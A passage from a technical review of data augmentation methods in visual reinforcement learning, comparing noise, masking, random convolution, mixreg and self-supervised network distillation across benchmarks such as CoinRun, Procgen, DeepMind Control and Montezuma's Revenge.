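| 0 | 51.4% | 57.2% |
| 300 | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| 500 | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| 550 | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| 600 | training failed | training failed |

The best noise strength is just below the level at which training fails. At higher strengths, the images were so distorted that answers based on them earned almost no reward. Accuracy on new geometry problems also fell to 43.9% when the noise was kept constant throughout training.

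Noise makes the answers more varied, but a simpler way to do this is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. Liu and colleagues tried several temperatures without noise. The best averaged 56.7% over all six tests, compared with 58.5% for NoisyRollout, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. The benefit was smaller in a model with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, where the average over the five other benchmarks rose by only 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained less because it had already gone through reinforcement learning.

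These benchmarks test new kinds of questions, mostly in mathematics, and Liu and colleagues did not add noise to the test images. The results therefore show that noise can improve learning, but they do not measure visual generalisation. Because the image encoder stayed frozen, the gain must come from how the model uses visual features.

### Blanking out parts of the input

Setting a reading to zero is the closest equivalent of tile masking for a state vector. In the offline experiments of Sinha and colleagues, zeroing one random reading lowered the average score from 50 to 45, but the effect differed between robots. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, improved on all four datasets, from 46 to 52 on average. The one-legged hopper and the walker got worse on all of theirs, with average scores dropping from about 52 to 43 for the hopper and 41 for the walker. These two robots can fall over,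 which ends the attempt, so a missing angle or speed probably lowers their scores more.

In the game, zeroing three numerical readings was associated with better results. Yadgaroff and colleagues trained on the original recordings alongside three altered copies, so a quarter of the data stayed intact, which may have limited the damage. Even so, zeroing the map's category codes was associated with half the normal success rate.

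Khraishi and Okhrati used a much harsher version of masking. By their definition, each reading had only a one in ten chance of being kept. TD3 lost 30% of its return when they applied this masking at one step in twenty, and 80% when they applied it at every step.

Masking a value in a state vector with zero is particularly misleading because zero is also a possible reading. A joint angle of zero may mean that the joint is straight, so the agent has no way to tell that the true value is missing. A black square in an image is usually easier to recognise as a gap, and the surrounding pixels may show what it covers.

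Blanking parts of an image has had mixed results. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues improved scores on new levels by covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. On the DeepMind Control Suite, however, Huang, Peng and colleagues report in *Spectrum Random Masking for Generalization in Image-based Reinforcement Learning* that adding cutout to an agent already trained with random shifts lowered its performance, even though half of the frames stayed uncovered. They point out that a rectangle can remove the object the agent must control, such as the cart and pole.

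At least two things could explain the difference between the two results. A CoinRun level contains many objects, and a rectangle often covers decoration, whereas a control task may have only one small body that matters. The learning algorithms also differ. Cobbe and colleagues used PPO, while Huang and colleagues used a form of Q-learning that also altered the images used to compute the training targets. A rectangle over the pole could then corrupt both the critic's estimate and its training target.

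Dropout inside the network also hurt performance. It lowered returns in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and in the offline arm tasks, dropping 30% of the neurons in the critic reduced average success from 39% to 31%.

### Removing frequencies instead of squares

Huang and colleagues designed their own method to avoid erasing objects. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves that each stretch across the whole picture. Slow waves, with low frequencies, carry broad areas of colour and shading. Fast waves carry sharp edges and fine texture. Spectrum random masking removes a few of these waves in three steps:

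1. Transform each colour channel into its frequencies and arrange them with the slowest in the centre.
2. Draw two circles around the centre, with radii *r*₁ and *r*₂, and set everything between them to zero.
3. Transform the result back into an image.

The radii change at random from batch to batch. The ring is at most 0.05 wide, on a scale where the corner of the frequency map lies 0.5 from the centre, so it removes only a narrow band of frequencies. Every frame in a stack loses the same band, and half of the batches stay unchanged.

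Each wave covers the whole image, so removing some waves makes every object a little blurrier, flatter or more rippled, but rarely makes one disappear. Like tile masking, the method is meant to keep the agent from depending on any single part of the input, but the parts are waves instead of tiles, so its success is not evidence that hiding tiles works.

Huang and colleagues also filled the ring with the frequencies of random noise or of another training image. Both versions beat the agent without masking, but setting the ring to zero worked best overall. A fixed ring was usually less effective than one that moved. Removing low frequencies slowed learning at first, probably because networks tend to learn broad patterns before fine ones. But it later gave better results than removing high frequencies.

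### Learning what to hide

A random mask hides useful and useless pixels alike. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small network, the masker, to hide only distractions, defined as pixels that could take any value without changing the best action or the expected reward.

The masker gives each pixel a weight *m* between 0 and 1, and the agent receives *m* times the pixel's original value. A weight of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a weight near 0 turns it almost black. The masker has about 10,000 parameters, 0.2% of the agent's total, and is trained to reduce the critic's error, without labels showing which objects matter. If it hides the pole, the critic can no longer predict the reward well, so the next updates make the pole visible again.

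Darkening a background that never changes does little to reduce the critic's error, because such a background does no harm during training. The masker therefore also needs a random disturbance to learn from. MaDi uses random overlay, which blends the image with unrelated pictures. The background then varies while the value of the situation stays the same, so darkening it removes a source of error.

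Grooten and colleagues trained agents with and without overlay, then tested them with the entire background replaced by video. They averaged the scores over six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

| | No overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| No masker | 175 | 481 |
| Masker | 183 | 664 |

The masker made almost no difference on its own. With overlay it added an average of 183 points, although much of this came from the task of catching a ball in a cup, where the score rose from 327 to 758. Without that task, the average gain is 134 points. None of the algorithms tested learned well when trained directly on video backgrounds, so that was not a substitute for augmentation.

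After training, random masking is normally turned off and the agent sees the full image, but a learned mask remains part of the agent and must handle scenes it has never seen. A mistake in the learned mask can then hide something essential from both the actor and the critic.

Masked reconstruction hides random parts of the observation and trains the agent's network to recover them. Grooten and colleagues cite *Mask-based Latent Reconstruction for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) as an example. This extra task pushes the network to learn how the parts of a scene fit together, even when rewards are rare. But recovering a hidden cloud can count as much as recovering a hidden obstacle, so the task does not by itself teach the agent which of them matters.

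Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with a camera at its tip. The arm had to move the camera towards a red circle on a monitor and keep the circle in the centre of the view. The rest of the screen was white during training and showed videos during the test. The table gives the average reward per step, out of a maximum of 4, near the end of each attempt, by which time the arm should have reached the circle.

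| | White background | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1.38 | 0.32 |
| Random cropping | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| Overlay (SVEA) | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Overlay and masker (MaDi) | 1.95 | 0.74 |

MaDi scored highest on both backgrounds, but it lost 62% of its reward when the videos appeared, compared with 60% for SVEA. The masker's proportional advantage over SVEA was about as large on the white screen as on the videos, which suggests that it helped the arm learn the task but gave it little extra protection from the new background. All the arms moved more slowly in front of the videos. The researchers also chose videos without strong reds, so the test does not show whether the masker could distinguish the target from another red object.

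Another augmentation, splice, uses colour thresholds chosen for each task. It often gave MaDi sharper masks than overlay did, and a higher average score on hard video (751 against 664). But occasionally MaDi failed completely with splice because the masker turned the whole image black, which left the agent with no visual information. Grooten and colleagues do not know why this happens.

Once every pixel is nearly black, training may be unable to bring the image back, because the masker's output function is a sigmoid. Its slope at an output of *m* is *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.25 at *m* = 0.5, where the masker starts, and about 0.01 at *m* = 0.01. The same error signal therefore changes the mask about 25 times more slowly at *m* = 0.01. This could explain why a black mask persists, but not what first produces it.

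### Which changes in appearance do they help with?

Noise hides fine detail but not broad areas of colour, so it should help most against fine-grained changes, such as a grainy camera image, and little against a new wall colour. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Gaussian noise protected image classifiers against fine-grained changes. For agents this is still a prediction, because none of the studies above trained an agent on pixel noise alone and then changed its background.

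Frequency masking has more direct evidence. The table compares an agent trained with random shifts to the same agent with frequency masking added, averaged over five control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. (Huang and colleagues give 876 for the first entry, but their scores for the five tasks average 862.)

| | Easy colours | Hard colours | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shift | 862 | 603 | 578 | 139 |
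| Random shift and frequency masking | 935 | 833 | 754 | 227 |

Removing a narrow band of frequencies from the training images helped with every kind of change, and most with hard colours, where it added 230 points. On hard video the agent still failed most of the time. A moving background changes many frequencies at once, whereas the training images lacked only one narrow band.

The benefit of learned masks, by contrast, depends on how much irrelevant material the new scene contains. In the original scene, MaDi scored 865 and SVEA 875. On easy video, which leaves the ground visible, MaDi scored 863 and SVEA 845. The large gain came on hard video, where everything behind the robot is new. MaDi also led by 459 to 363 in a test that changed the background and the robot's colours and tilted the camera. Most of that lead again came from the ball and cup task. On the other five tasks, MaDi averaged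 455 and SVEA 415.

Of these methods, tile masking has the weakest support for handling changes in appearance. A new background alters every visible tile, and hiding some tiles during training does not prepare the agent for different colours in the rest.

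## How much does random convolution improve performance on unseen visuals?

Of the three augmentations, random convolution has the strongest evidence that it helps agents handle new appearances. It can more than double an agent's success rate when a test changes only colours and textures. The evidence is mixed for tests that also change level layouts, and in some games the score falls sharply. For moving video backgrounds, blending unrelated pictures into the observations works better.

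### One level, new backgrounds

In the one-level CoinRun test, Lee and colleagues trained agents for 100 million steps against a blue desert and tested them on 26 other backgrounds, including grassland, a seabed and outer space. The table shows average success over three runs.

| Added to PPO | Training background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 34.6% |
| Dropout | 100% | 25.3% |
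| Penalty on large weights | 98.3% | 34.1% |
| Batch normalisation | 93.3% | 31.5% |
| Greyscale | 100% | 26.9% |
| Random inversion of brightness | 95.0% | 37.5% |
| Cutout | 100% | 41.9% |
| Colour jitter | 100% | 43.1% |
| Random convolution | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Random convolution and feature matching | 100% | 78.1% |

Dropout, the weight penalty and batch normalisation (which rescales the features inside the network) are general remedies for overfitting, and none of them helped here. Random convolution with feature matching beat plain PPO by 43.5 points, about ten times the spread between runs, so three runs are enough to establish the gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the random convolution, since feature matching contributed 1.4 points, which is less than the spread.

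Random convolution's advantage over colour jitter is harder to interpret. Jitter changes the colours less, and Lee and colleagues did not report a stronger version, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the convolution itself and how much from the larger colour changes.

### Many levels, new artwork

In the larger CoinRun test, agents trained on 500 levels and were then tested on levels with new artwork and new layouts. PPO with cutout succeeded in 39.8% of the unseen levels, and Lee and colleagues' full method succeeded in 58.7%.

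This gain is smaller than in the one-level test. The agent succeeded in 99.6% of its training levels but still failed in four out of ten new ones. Some of those failures probably come from the new layouts rather than the new artwork.

### A maze and a robot arm

The same researchers ran tests in two 3D environments. In DeepMind Lab, a first-person maze, the agent had 90 seconds to collect as many goal objects as possible, at ten points each. The test kept the maze's layout but used 36 unfamiliar combinations of wall and floor styles. In the second environment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block from a table. Its network received an image and the arm's joint positions and speeds. The test changed the look of the table, floor and block.

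They also compared random convolution with domain randomisation, in which plain PPO was trained on several versions of each scene. The table gives scores in unfamiliar scenes, with the spread over three runs.

| | PPO, one training scene | PPO, several training scenes | Random convolution, one training scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 218.3 ± 99.2 (16 scenes) | 358.2 ± 81.5 |
| Block lifting | 59.2 ± 31.9 | 168.8 ± 155.8 (25 scenes) | 356.8 ± 15.4 |

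The agent with random convolution scored 368.0 in its training maze, where plain PPO scored 352.5. Its score barely dropped when the maze's surfaces changed, which is the paper's clearest sign that only the change in appearance caused plain PPO's trouble in the maze.

The paper is inconsistent about one baseline score in the maze. Its introduction, which compares random convolution with cutout, lists 55.4 points for cutout, but the results table lists 55.4 for plain PPO, so one of the two labels is probably wrong. The block lifting scores are consistent, with 31.3 for cutout and 59.2 for plain PPO.

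Random convolution beat domain randomisation in both tests, but it also gave the agent more visual variety. The one-level CoinRun runs lasted 100 million steps, or about 12,000 iterations of 8,192 steps each, and nine in ten iterations used a new filter. The agent therefore saw roughly 11,000 different looks, compared with 16 or 25 with domain randomisation. A simulator that produced thousands of random scenes might close the performance gap. Domain randomisation's results in block lifting also varied widely between runs, with a spread of 155.8.

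### What each part of the method contributes

On the 500-level test, Lee and colleagues varied α, the share of images they left unfiltered. Performance on unseen levels was best at α = 0.1, the value they used elsewhere.

Besides trying the random layer deeper in the network, the researchers put it in the residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. This improved generalisation but did not outperform a filter at the input.

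**Averaging at test time.** The finished agent averages its action probabilities over ten random filters:

π(*a*|*o*) ≈ (1/10) Σ π(*a*|*õ*ₘ).

If the right action has a probability of 0.8 under nine of the filters and 0.1 under a tenth that washes out an obstacle, the average is 0.73. An agent with only the tenth filter would usually choose the wrong action for as long as it kept that filter. Lee and colleagues found that more filters raised the success rate and made it steadier, with little further gain beyond about ten. Using ten filters requires ten passes through the network for every action. Since each draw has a one in ten chance of leaving the image unchanged, about 65% of sets of ten include at least one unchanged image.

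### Weaker results on Procgen

Laskin and colleagues tested eight augmentations with PPO on three Procgen games. They used the plug-in approach, without feature matching. The scores below are averages over three runs on unseen levels.

| Game | Training levels | PPO | Random convolution | Best augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 100 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 (crop) |
| BigFish | 200 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 6.7 (crop) |
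| StarPilot | 100 | 18.0 | 7.4 | 22.4 (coloured cutout) |
| StarPilot | 200 | 20.3 | 11.0 | 24.5 (both kinds of cutout) |
| Jumper | 100 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 (colour jitter) |
| Jumper | 200 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.9 (colour jitter) |

In BigFish and StarPilot, random convolution was the worst or tied for worst of the eight augmentations, cutting PPO's score by 46% to 72%. But when the same team repeated the 500-level CoinRun test with new artwork, random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutout all helped more than cropping.

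One likely reason is that ordinary Procgen training already shows the agent many backgrounds, so a filter adds less. Ko and Ok's results support this, since their gains from random convolution were much larger with one training background than with several. StarPilot is also a shooting game, so the filter may scramble its small projectiles, though nobody has tested this directly.

Raileanu and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' full method on all 16 Procgen games, with ten runs each. On unseen levels, it averaged 78.0% of plain PPO's return. The shortfall came from six games (BigFish, StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder, Chaser and Dodgeball), where the method scored 60% of PPO's return or less. In the other ten, it averaged about 105%.

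The next table gives the score on training levels before each arrow and the score on unseen levels after it. The last column shows results for Igl and colleagues' information bottleneck with selective noise injection, which uses no random filters.

| Game | PPO | Random convolution and feature matching | Noise inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 → 4.0 | 6.0 → 0.6 | 19.1 → 0.8 |
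| StarPilot | 29.8 → 24.7 | 26.3 → 8.8 | 26.7 → 4.9 |
| BossFight | 8.5 → 7.7 | 5.6 → 1.7 | 7.9 → 1.0 |
| Leaper | 5.5 → 4.9 | 3.2 → 6.2 | 2.7 → 6.8 |

The two methods have little in common, but they collapse in the same games, and in Leaper both do about twice as well on unseen levels as on the levels they trained on. The noise method lost more than half of its training score in all six of the problem games. Raileanu and colleagues ran both methods from their original authors' code and built everything else on a different version of PPO. Some difference in how they evaluated that code could therefore explain much of the pattern. The weakness in BigFish and StarPilot is probably real, because Laskin and colleagues found it as well. The 78% average deserves less trust. (The table of unseen scores also gives PPO 11.7 in Dodgeball, but only 1.7 fits the paper's own averages.)

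Raileanu and colleagues found random convolution to be the best of eight augmentations in only two games, the platform games CoinRun and Jumper. They also tried learning the filter's weights instead of drawing them at random. They trained the filter on 90% of each batch of experience and adjusted it to improve results on the remaining 10%. On unseen levels, the learned filter averaged 101.2% of PPO's return, which is almost no improvement.

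### Mixing observations instead

In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) argue that augmentations such as cutout, cropping and random convolution add little diversity. They call these changes local because each one alters a single observation without regard to the other training levels.

Their alternative, mixreg, blends two observations from the same batch:

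*õ* = λ*o*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*o*ⱼ.

It blends the training targets in the same proportion. If λ is 0.7 and the two observations have value targets of 10 and 2, the blend's target is 7.6. It blends the advantages the same way and takes the action from whichever observation has the larger weight. The weights are random, and in about two thirds of blends one observation makes up more than 90% of the picture.

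On six Procgen games with 500 training levels, mixreg clearly outperformed plain PPO. Cutout with colours, cropping and both versions of random convolution did worse than mixreg, and in some games worse than PPO. Raileanu and colleagues later tested mixreg on all 16 Procgen games, where its return was 114.6% of PPO's.

The word "local" fits layouts better than colours. A random filter can change every colour in the picture, but it never moves a platform, and Procgen's unseen levels have new layouts. The criticism has little force in the one-level CoinRun test, where only colour varies. Variety also doesn't fully explain mixreg's gains. When Wang and colleagues blended the images but not the targets, they saw no improvement over PPO in some games. They found that blending both produced smoother value estimates, which may matter as much as the new pictures.

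Wang and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' method without averaging over ten filters, which probably reduced its performance somewhat. They also found that Laskin and colleagues' published cropping code cut a 64-pixel window out of a 64-pixel image, which left the image unchanged. This makes the crop scores in the earlier table hard to interpret, but not the random convolution scores.

### New colours or new pictures?

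On the DeepMind Control Suite, according to Sun and colleagues, random convolution works best when the test changes colours, and random overlay works best for video backgrounds. They trained their own method separately with each augmentation, then reported results for the convolution agents on the hard colour tests and the overlay agents on the video tests.

The rule fits what the two augmentations do. A random convolution turns a plain background into another plain background, so the agent never has to ignore unfamiliar outlines. Overlay puts trees, buildings and furniture behind and across the robot, which is much closer to a video. But it leaves half of the original colour in every pixel, so it prepares the agent less well for a robot that changes colour completely.

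Their method, SCPL, adds three requirements to soft actor-critic:

- **Consistent values.** The critic learns the same target from the clean image and the disturbed one, as in SVEA. It must also give nearly the same value when a mask hides all but the pixels that most affect its output. SCPL applies this second rule to both versions of the image.
- **Predictable features.** An extra network predicts the reward and the next observation's features, again from both versions.
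- **Consistent actions.** The actor gets the same KL penalty as in DrAC.

The scores are averages over five tasks, and the maximum score is 1,000. SGQN is an earlier method that applies the masking rule to clean images.

| | Hard colours | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no augmentation | 411 | 300 | 145 |
| SVEA | 895 | 848 | 467 |
| SGQN | 870 | 906 | 747 |
| SCPL | 930 | 930 | 853 |

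The hard colour test is close to solved, with only a few dozen points between the methods, but their scores differ more on hard video. On hard video, adding only the value rule to soft actor-critic gave 733 points, adding the action penalty as well gave 819, and adding the predictions gave 853. SCPL's colour score is uncertain because a second table in the paper lists 893 for the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. SCPL also benefits from a disturbance chosen to match the test, which a designer couldn't choose without knowing what change to expect.

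Sun and colleagues support the action penalty with a theorem. It limits how much return an agent can lose when its action probabilities shift by at most α between the training and test images (α here is half the sum of the absolute differences, and has nothing to do with the share of clean images):

loss ≤ 2εγα² / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest possible advantage in absolute terms. As printed, the bound is too strong. Suppose a good action earns a reward of 1 on the next step and a bad one earns 0, with γ = 0.9. One policy picks the good action 51% of the time and the other 50%. Their returns are 4.59 and 4.50, a loss of 0.09, but the formula allows only 0.008. The proof counts what happens after the policies first disagree and omits the cost of that first disagreement. The paper's own two lemmas give a valid bound, 2εα/(1 − γ), which is exactly 0.09 in this example. The practical lesson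 survives, since a smaller shift in the action probabilities still guarantees a smaller loss. The guarantee just improves more slowly than the theorem promises.

SCPL also did well in CARLA, a driving simulator. After training at noon in clear weather, it drove an average of 352 units of distance without a collision in five other kinds of weather, compared with 208 for SGQN. It drove 643 units in the training weather, so its distance still fell by nearly half in the new conditions. Some of the test weather also made the road slippery, and image augmentation can't prepare an agent for that.

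### Where the technique stands now

Recent work seldom uses random convolution as the main method. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) picks either overlay or random convolution for each training batch, with equal probability. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) uses overlay by default and tests random convolution as a replacement.

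VIGOR trains an agent that plans with a world model, a network that predicts how the features of a scene will change after each action. A new background can distort the initial features, and the error then grows with every predicted step. During training, half of each batch gets only small random shifts, while the other half gets shifts and an overlay. The model must predict the same target features from both halves, and those targets come from mildly shifted images of what actually happened next.

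Park and colleagues averaged scores over seven kinds of visual change and ten runs. On six DeepMind Control tasks, VIGOR scored 778, frequency masking 752, SVEA 726 and random shift alone 626. On four harder tasks with a simulated robot arm, the scores were 132, 92, 83 and 41, in the same order. These averages can't be compared with those in the SCPL table because the tasks and visual changes differ.

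When Park and colleagues swapped the overlay for random convolution on three control tasks, the agent still handled new visuals well, but the overlay gave better results. They conclude that the consistency requirements drive the robustness, whichever augmentation disturbs the images. Their ablations, on two tasks from each benchmark, support a weaker claim, that the requirements and the overlay both matter. Without the requirements, the agent kept 76% of its score on the control tasks and 33% on the arm tasks. With random shifts but no overlay, it kept 83% and 47%.

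VIGOR did best when half of its images were mildly treated, compared with 10% for Lee and colleagues. On the control tasks, it kept only 62% of its score when every image got the overlay. A world model may need more undisturbed examples because its errors build up from step to step, although the two studies also used different disturbances.

Newer methods score much higher than SVEA on hard video. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports scores on four tasks, which average 506 for SVEA, 703 for SGQN, 807 for its own method and 861 for the earlier SMG. Its method leads on three of the four tasks, but scores 490 against SMG's 910 on spinning an object with a finger.

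On Procgen, mixreg and DrAC both have higher published averages than Lee and colleagues' method, though the doubts already described about its 78% figure still apply. The recent studies offer no higher scores on Lee and colleagues' CoinRun and maze tests, because neither Sun and colleagues nor Park and colleagues ran them. Neither group included the original method in its main comparisons.

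## What happened when all three were combined in a shallow target model?

Pecháč and colleagues expected the combination of noise, tile masking and random convolution to work best, but noise alone or noise with tile masking did better. They suggested that their target model was probably too shallow to benefit from all three. They did not repeat the comparison with a deeper model, so this is a guess, and other explanations also fit the result.

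Unlike the experiments on new backgrounds, this one used the disturbances to train a separate network that helps judge whether an observation is new, rather than the actor or critic. It also measured how well the agent explored, in a game whose appearance stayed the same.

### Rewarding an agent for finding something new

Some games give rewards so rarely that an agent choosing random actions almost never finds one. A standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has 24 rooms in its first level and where even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, a bonus the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar observations. In a game with few possible states, the program could count visits to each state and give a bonus of 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit. This fails when the states are images, because most of them never repeat exactly.

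Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced counting with prediction. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks that both receive the current observation. The target model has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. The predictor model learns to produce the same features for the observations the agent encounters. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the two outputs:

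*r*_int = ‖Φ_T(*o*) − Φ_P(*o*)‖²,

where Φ_T is the target model and Φ_P the predictor model. Suppose the target model outputs (0.6, −0.2) for a new room and the predictor model outputs (0.5, 0.1). The reward is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. After many visits the predictor model might output (0.58, −0.17), and the reward falls to 0.0013. The random features have no meaning of their own. They only give the predictor model something to learn that it will know better for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

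Burda and colleagues checked this idea on handwritten digits. They trained predictor models on many images of zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured the error on new images of that second digit. The error fell as the number of training images of that digit rose, so it worked as a rough measure of familiarity.

If the agent were instead rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation, anything random would stay rewarding forever. Burda and colleagues saw this happen in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent trained on these errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. RND avoids the problem because its target is a deterministic function of the current observation.

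RND averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for PPO alone and 4,753 for an average human player. Agents that received only the intrinsic reward still found more than half of the rooms.

### Why train the target model?

Pechác and colleagues identified three weaknesses in RND. It depends on a good choice of random weights, it gives similar rewards to most observations, and its rewards fade as the predictor model learns. Random features separated different rooms well but placed observations from the same room close together, so the predictor model could learn them all quickly, and small changes within a room produced almost no reward.

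Their alternative, self-supervised network distillation (SND), trains the target model as well. Self-supervised learning gets its training signal from the images themselves, without labels or rewards. The intrinsic reward is the same formula as in RND, and the agent maximises

*r* = *r*_ext + η*r*_int,

where *r*_ext is the game's reward and η sets the weight of the bonus, here 0.5. The predictor model still minimises its squared distance from the target model. (This target model is unrelated to the target network in Q-learning.)

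SND comes in three versions, which train the target model with different losses:

- **SND-V** brings the features of two copies of the same observation together and pushes the features of different observations apart.
- **SND-STD** learns to recognise which observations follow each other in time, using both the final features and the features at each image position. In early tests its features grew without limit, so Pecháč and colleagues added a penalty on large values.
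- **SND-VIC** brings consecutive observations together, keeps each feature varied across the batch, and discourages different features from carrying the same information.

Only SND-V needs artificial disturbances. The other two versions use the next frame as a natural variation of the current one.

The table shows the average reward per episode. In the Atari games (the first five rows), the agent received one point each time the game's score increased, however large the increase.

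| Game | PPO | RND | SND-V | SND-STD | SND-VIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.00 | 5.33 | 8.87 | 7.76 | 8.45 |
| Gravitar | 1.19 | 6.63 | 4.73 | 5.89 | 10.05 |
| Venture | 0.00 | 11.18 | 9.71 | 9.54 | 11.36 |
| Private Eye | 0.81 | 2.41 | 6.44 | 3.79 | 5.93 |
| Solaris | 8.08 | 3.84 | 3.96 | 11.61 | 10.85 |
| Caveflyer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.28 | 10.86 | 11.14 |
| CoinRun | 0.00 | 0.25 | 9.40 | 9.40 | 2.55 |
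| Jumper | 0.00 | 0.03 | 9.22 | 9.76 | 9.76 |
| Climber | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.63 | 1.48 | 6.62 |

In a tenth game, *Pitfall*, every method scored zero. SND-V beat RND in seven games, though only barely in *Solaris*, where PPO without any bonus did twice as well as either. The last four games come from Procgen. Pecháč and colleagues used individual levels that ordinary agents could not solve, to see whether SND could find the reward at the end, so these games do not test generalisation.

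They also write that, as far as they know, no method based on intrinsic motivation had previously completed the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. However, Burda and colleagues had already reported a run that visited all 24 rooms and completed the level once.

A separate test supports the claim that training the target model keeps the bonus from vanishing. Pecháč and colleagues recorded 2,700 observations from their best agent, trained each novelty detector on the earlier part of the recording and measured its error on later parts. RND's error shrank towards zero even for observations it had not seen. All three SND versions continued to produce much larger errors for unseen observations than for familiar ones.

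### Where the disturbances enter

SND-V trains its target model on pairs of observations. Half of the pairs show the same observation twice, and the rest are two different observations drawn at random from recent experience. The loss is

*L*_T = Σ (*g* − ‖*z* − *z*′‖²)²,

where *z* and *z*′ are the target model's features for the two images. The goal *g* is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a different pair.

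If both images in a matching pair were identical, their features would be identical too, so the loss would be zero and half of the pairs would contribute nothing to the target model's training. Augmenting the two copies separately makes them look different, so the model has to learn to produce similar features for both. The non-matching pairs prevent it from giving every image the same features.

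The formulas for the intrinsic reward and the predictor model's loss contain no disturbance, and the agent's own input is also undisturbed. This makes sense because disturbing the observation while computing the reward would make the bonus vary at random, even in a familiar room. The augmentation therefore affects the actor and critic only through the bonus.

The loss also penalizes small mismatches very little. For a matching pair it equals the distance to the fourth power, so it is 0.0625 at a distance of 0.5 but only 0.0001 at 0.1. Pecháč and colleagues tried using the plain squared distance for matching pairs, which pulls harder on images that are already close, but saw no improvement.

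### The comparison

They compared three settings on *Montezuma's Revenge*:

1. uniform noise of ±0.2 on every pixel;
2. tile masking and the same noise;
3. random convolution, tile masking and the same noise.

Noise was always applied, while masking and convolution were each applied with a probability of 0.5. If that probability applies to each image separately, and the two draws are independent, only a quarter of the images in the full combination received all three. In half of the matching pairs, only one copy would have passed through a random filter.

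Pecháč and colleagues judged the agents by game score, reward and number of rooms explored. They used noise because it is common in image training, masking because it forces the network to cope with incomplete information, and random convolution because it should direct the network towards informative features instead of the colours of textures. They expected the combination of all three to do best.

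Combining all three did not produce the best result in the shallow target model. The paper's results section lists the best setting as noise alone or noise with masking, but its discussion lists only noise with masking. The two settings probably performed similarly, and the discussion may mention only one of them for simplicity. According to both sections, adding random convolution did not help.

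The evidence for even this conclusion is thin. Pecháč and colleagues call these "several quick experiments" and show only learning curves, without a table of final scores or a statistical test of the differences. Results on this game also vary a lot between runs. In the main experiments, which used up to nine runs of 128 million steps, SND-V's average reward of 8.87 had a standard deviation of 2.79. Even there, the three SND versions did not differ significantly on this game.

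The short trials for other settings used two or three runs. If the augmentation test used three runs per setting with the same spread, the standard error of the difference between two settings would be about 2.3 points. A four-point difference could then easily be due to chance, and SND-V's advantage over RND on this game is only 3.5 points.

The comparison is also limited because no setting used random convolution alone, or with noise but no masking. The result therefore does not show whether random convolution is a poor choice for this novelty detector, or works well alone but not with the other two augmentations. There was also no setting without augmentation, so the comparison does not show how much noise and masking helped.

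### Was the target model too shallow?

The explanation is plausible, because some disturbances are easier for a network to cancel than others. A single convolutional layer can average away much of the noise, but a random filter is harder to undo. It can turn a bright shape on a dark background into a dark shape on a bright one, which reverses the output of an edge detector. The network can handle this by detecting each edge in both directions and adding the responses. The filter also changes how strong all the edges are, so the network must also compare each edge with the rest of the image. Extra layers could help with each of these steps.

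Pecháč and colleagues did not train both a shallow and a deep target model under all three settings, which would directly test whether depth is the problem. If it is, the full combination should match or outperform the other settings in the deep model. They attribute the result "probably" to the shallow target and recommend noise and masking only for shallow target models. They don't say how many layers would be enough.

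A separate experiment compared four network designs. In three of them, the target and predictor models were identical, with one or two fully connected layers after the convolutions. (In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input.) In the fourth, the predictor model had three fully connected layers and the target model had none. This design explored best, although it had the shallowest target model. In the paper's discussion, however, the winning target model has one fully connected layer.

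This doesn't refute the depth explanation, because the predictor model changed along with the target model, and extra fully connected layers may not help with random filters as extra convolutional layers would. But it suggests a drawback of depth. If the predictor model can't match the target model's outputs, its error stays high even on familiar observations, and the bonus no longer indicates novelty. A deeper target model might therefore learn the invariances better but make a worse novelty detector, unless the predictor model grows too.

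### Other explanations

Pecháč and colleagues do not discuss the following alternatives. They are inferences from how the method works, and more than one could be true.

Random convolution is known mainly for stopping agents from relying on colour, but for the Atari games the target model received a single greyscale frame of 96 × 96 pixels. The convolution could therefore change only brightness and fine detail. As calculated earlier, a filter is also much more likely to remove almost all the contrast from a greyscale image than from a colour one. The SND agents received colour images in the Procgen games, but Pecháč and colleagues compared the augmentations only on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

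The game also looks the same throughout training and testing, so the agent never needs to cope with a recoloured version. Differences in brightness between rooms may even be useful, because they help show that a room is new.

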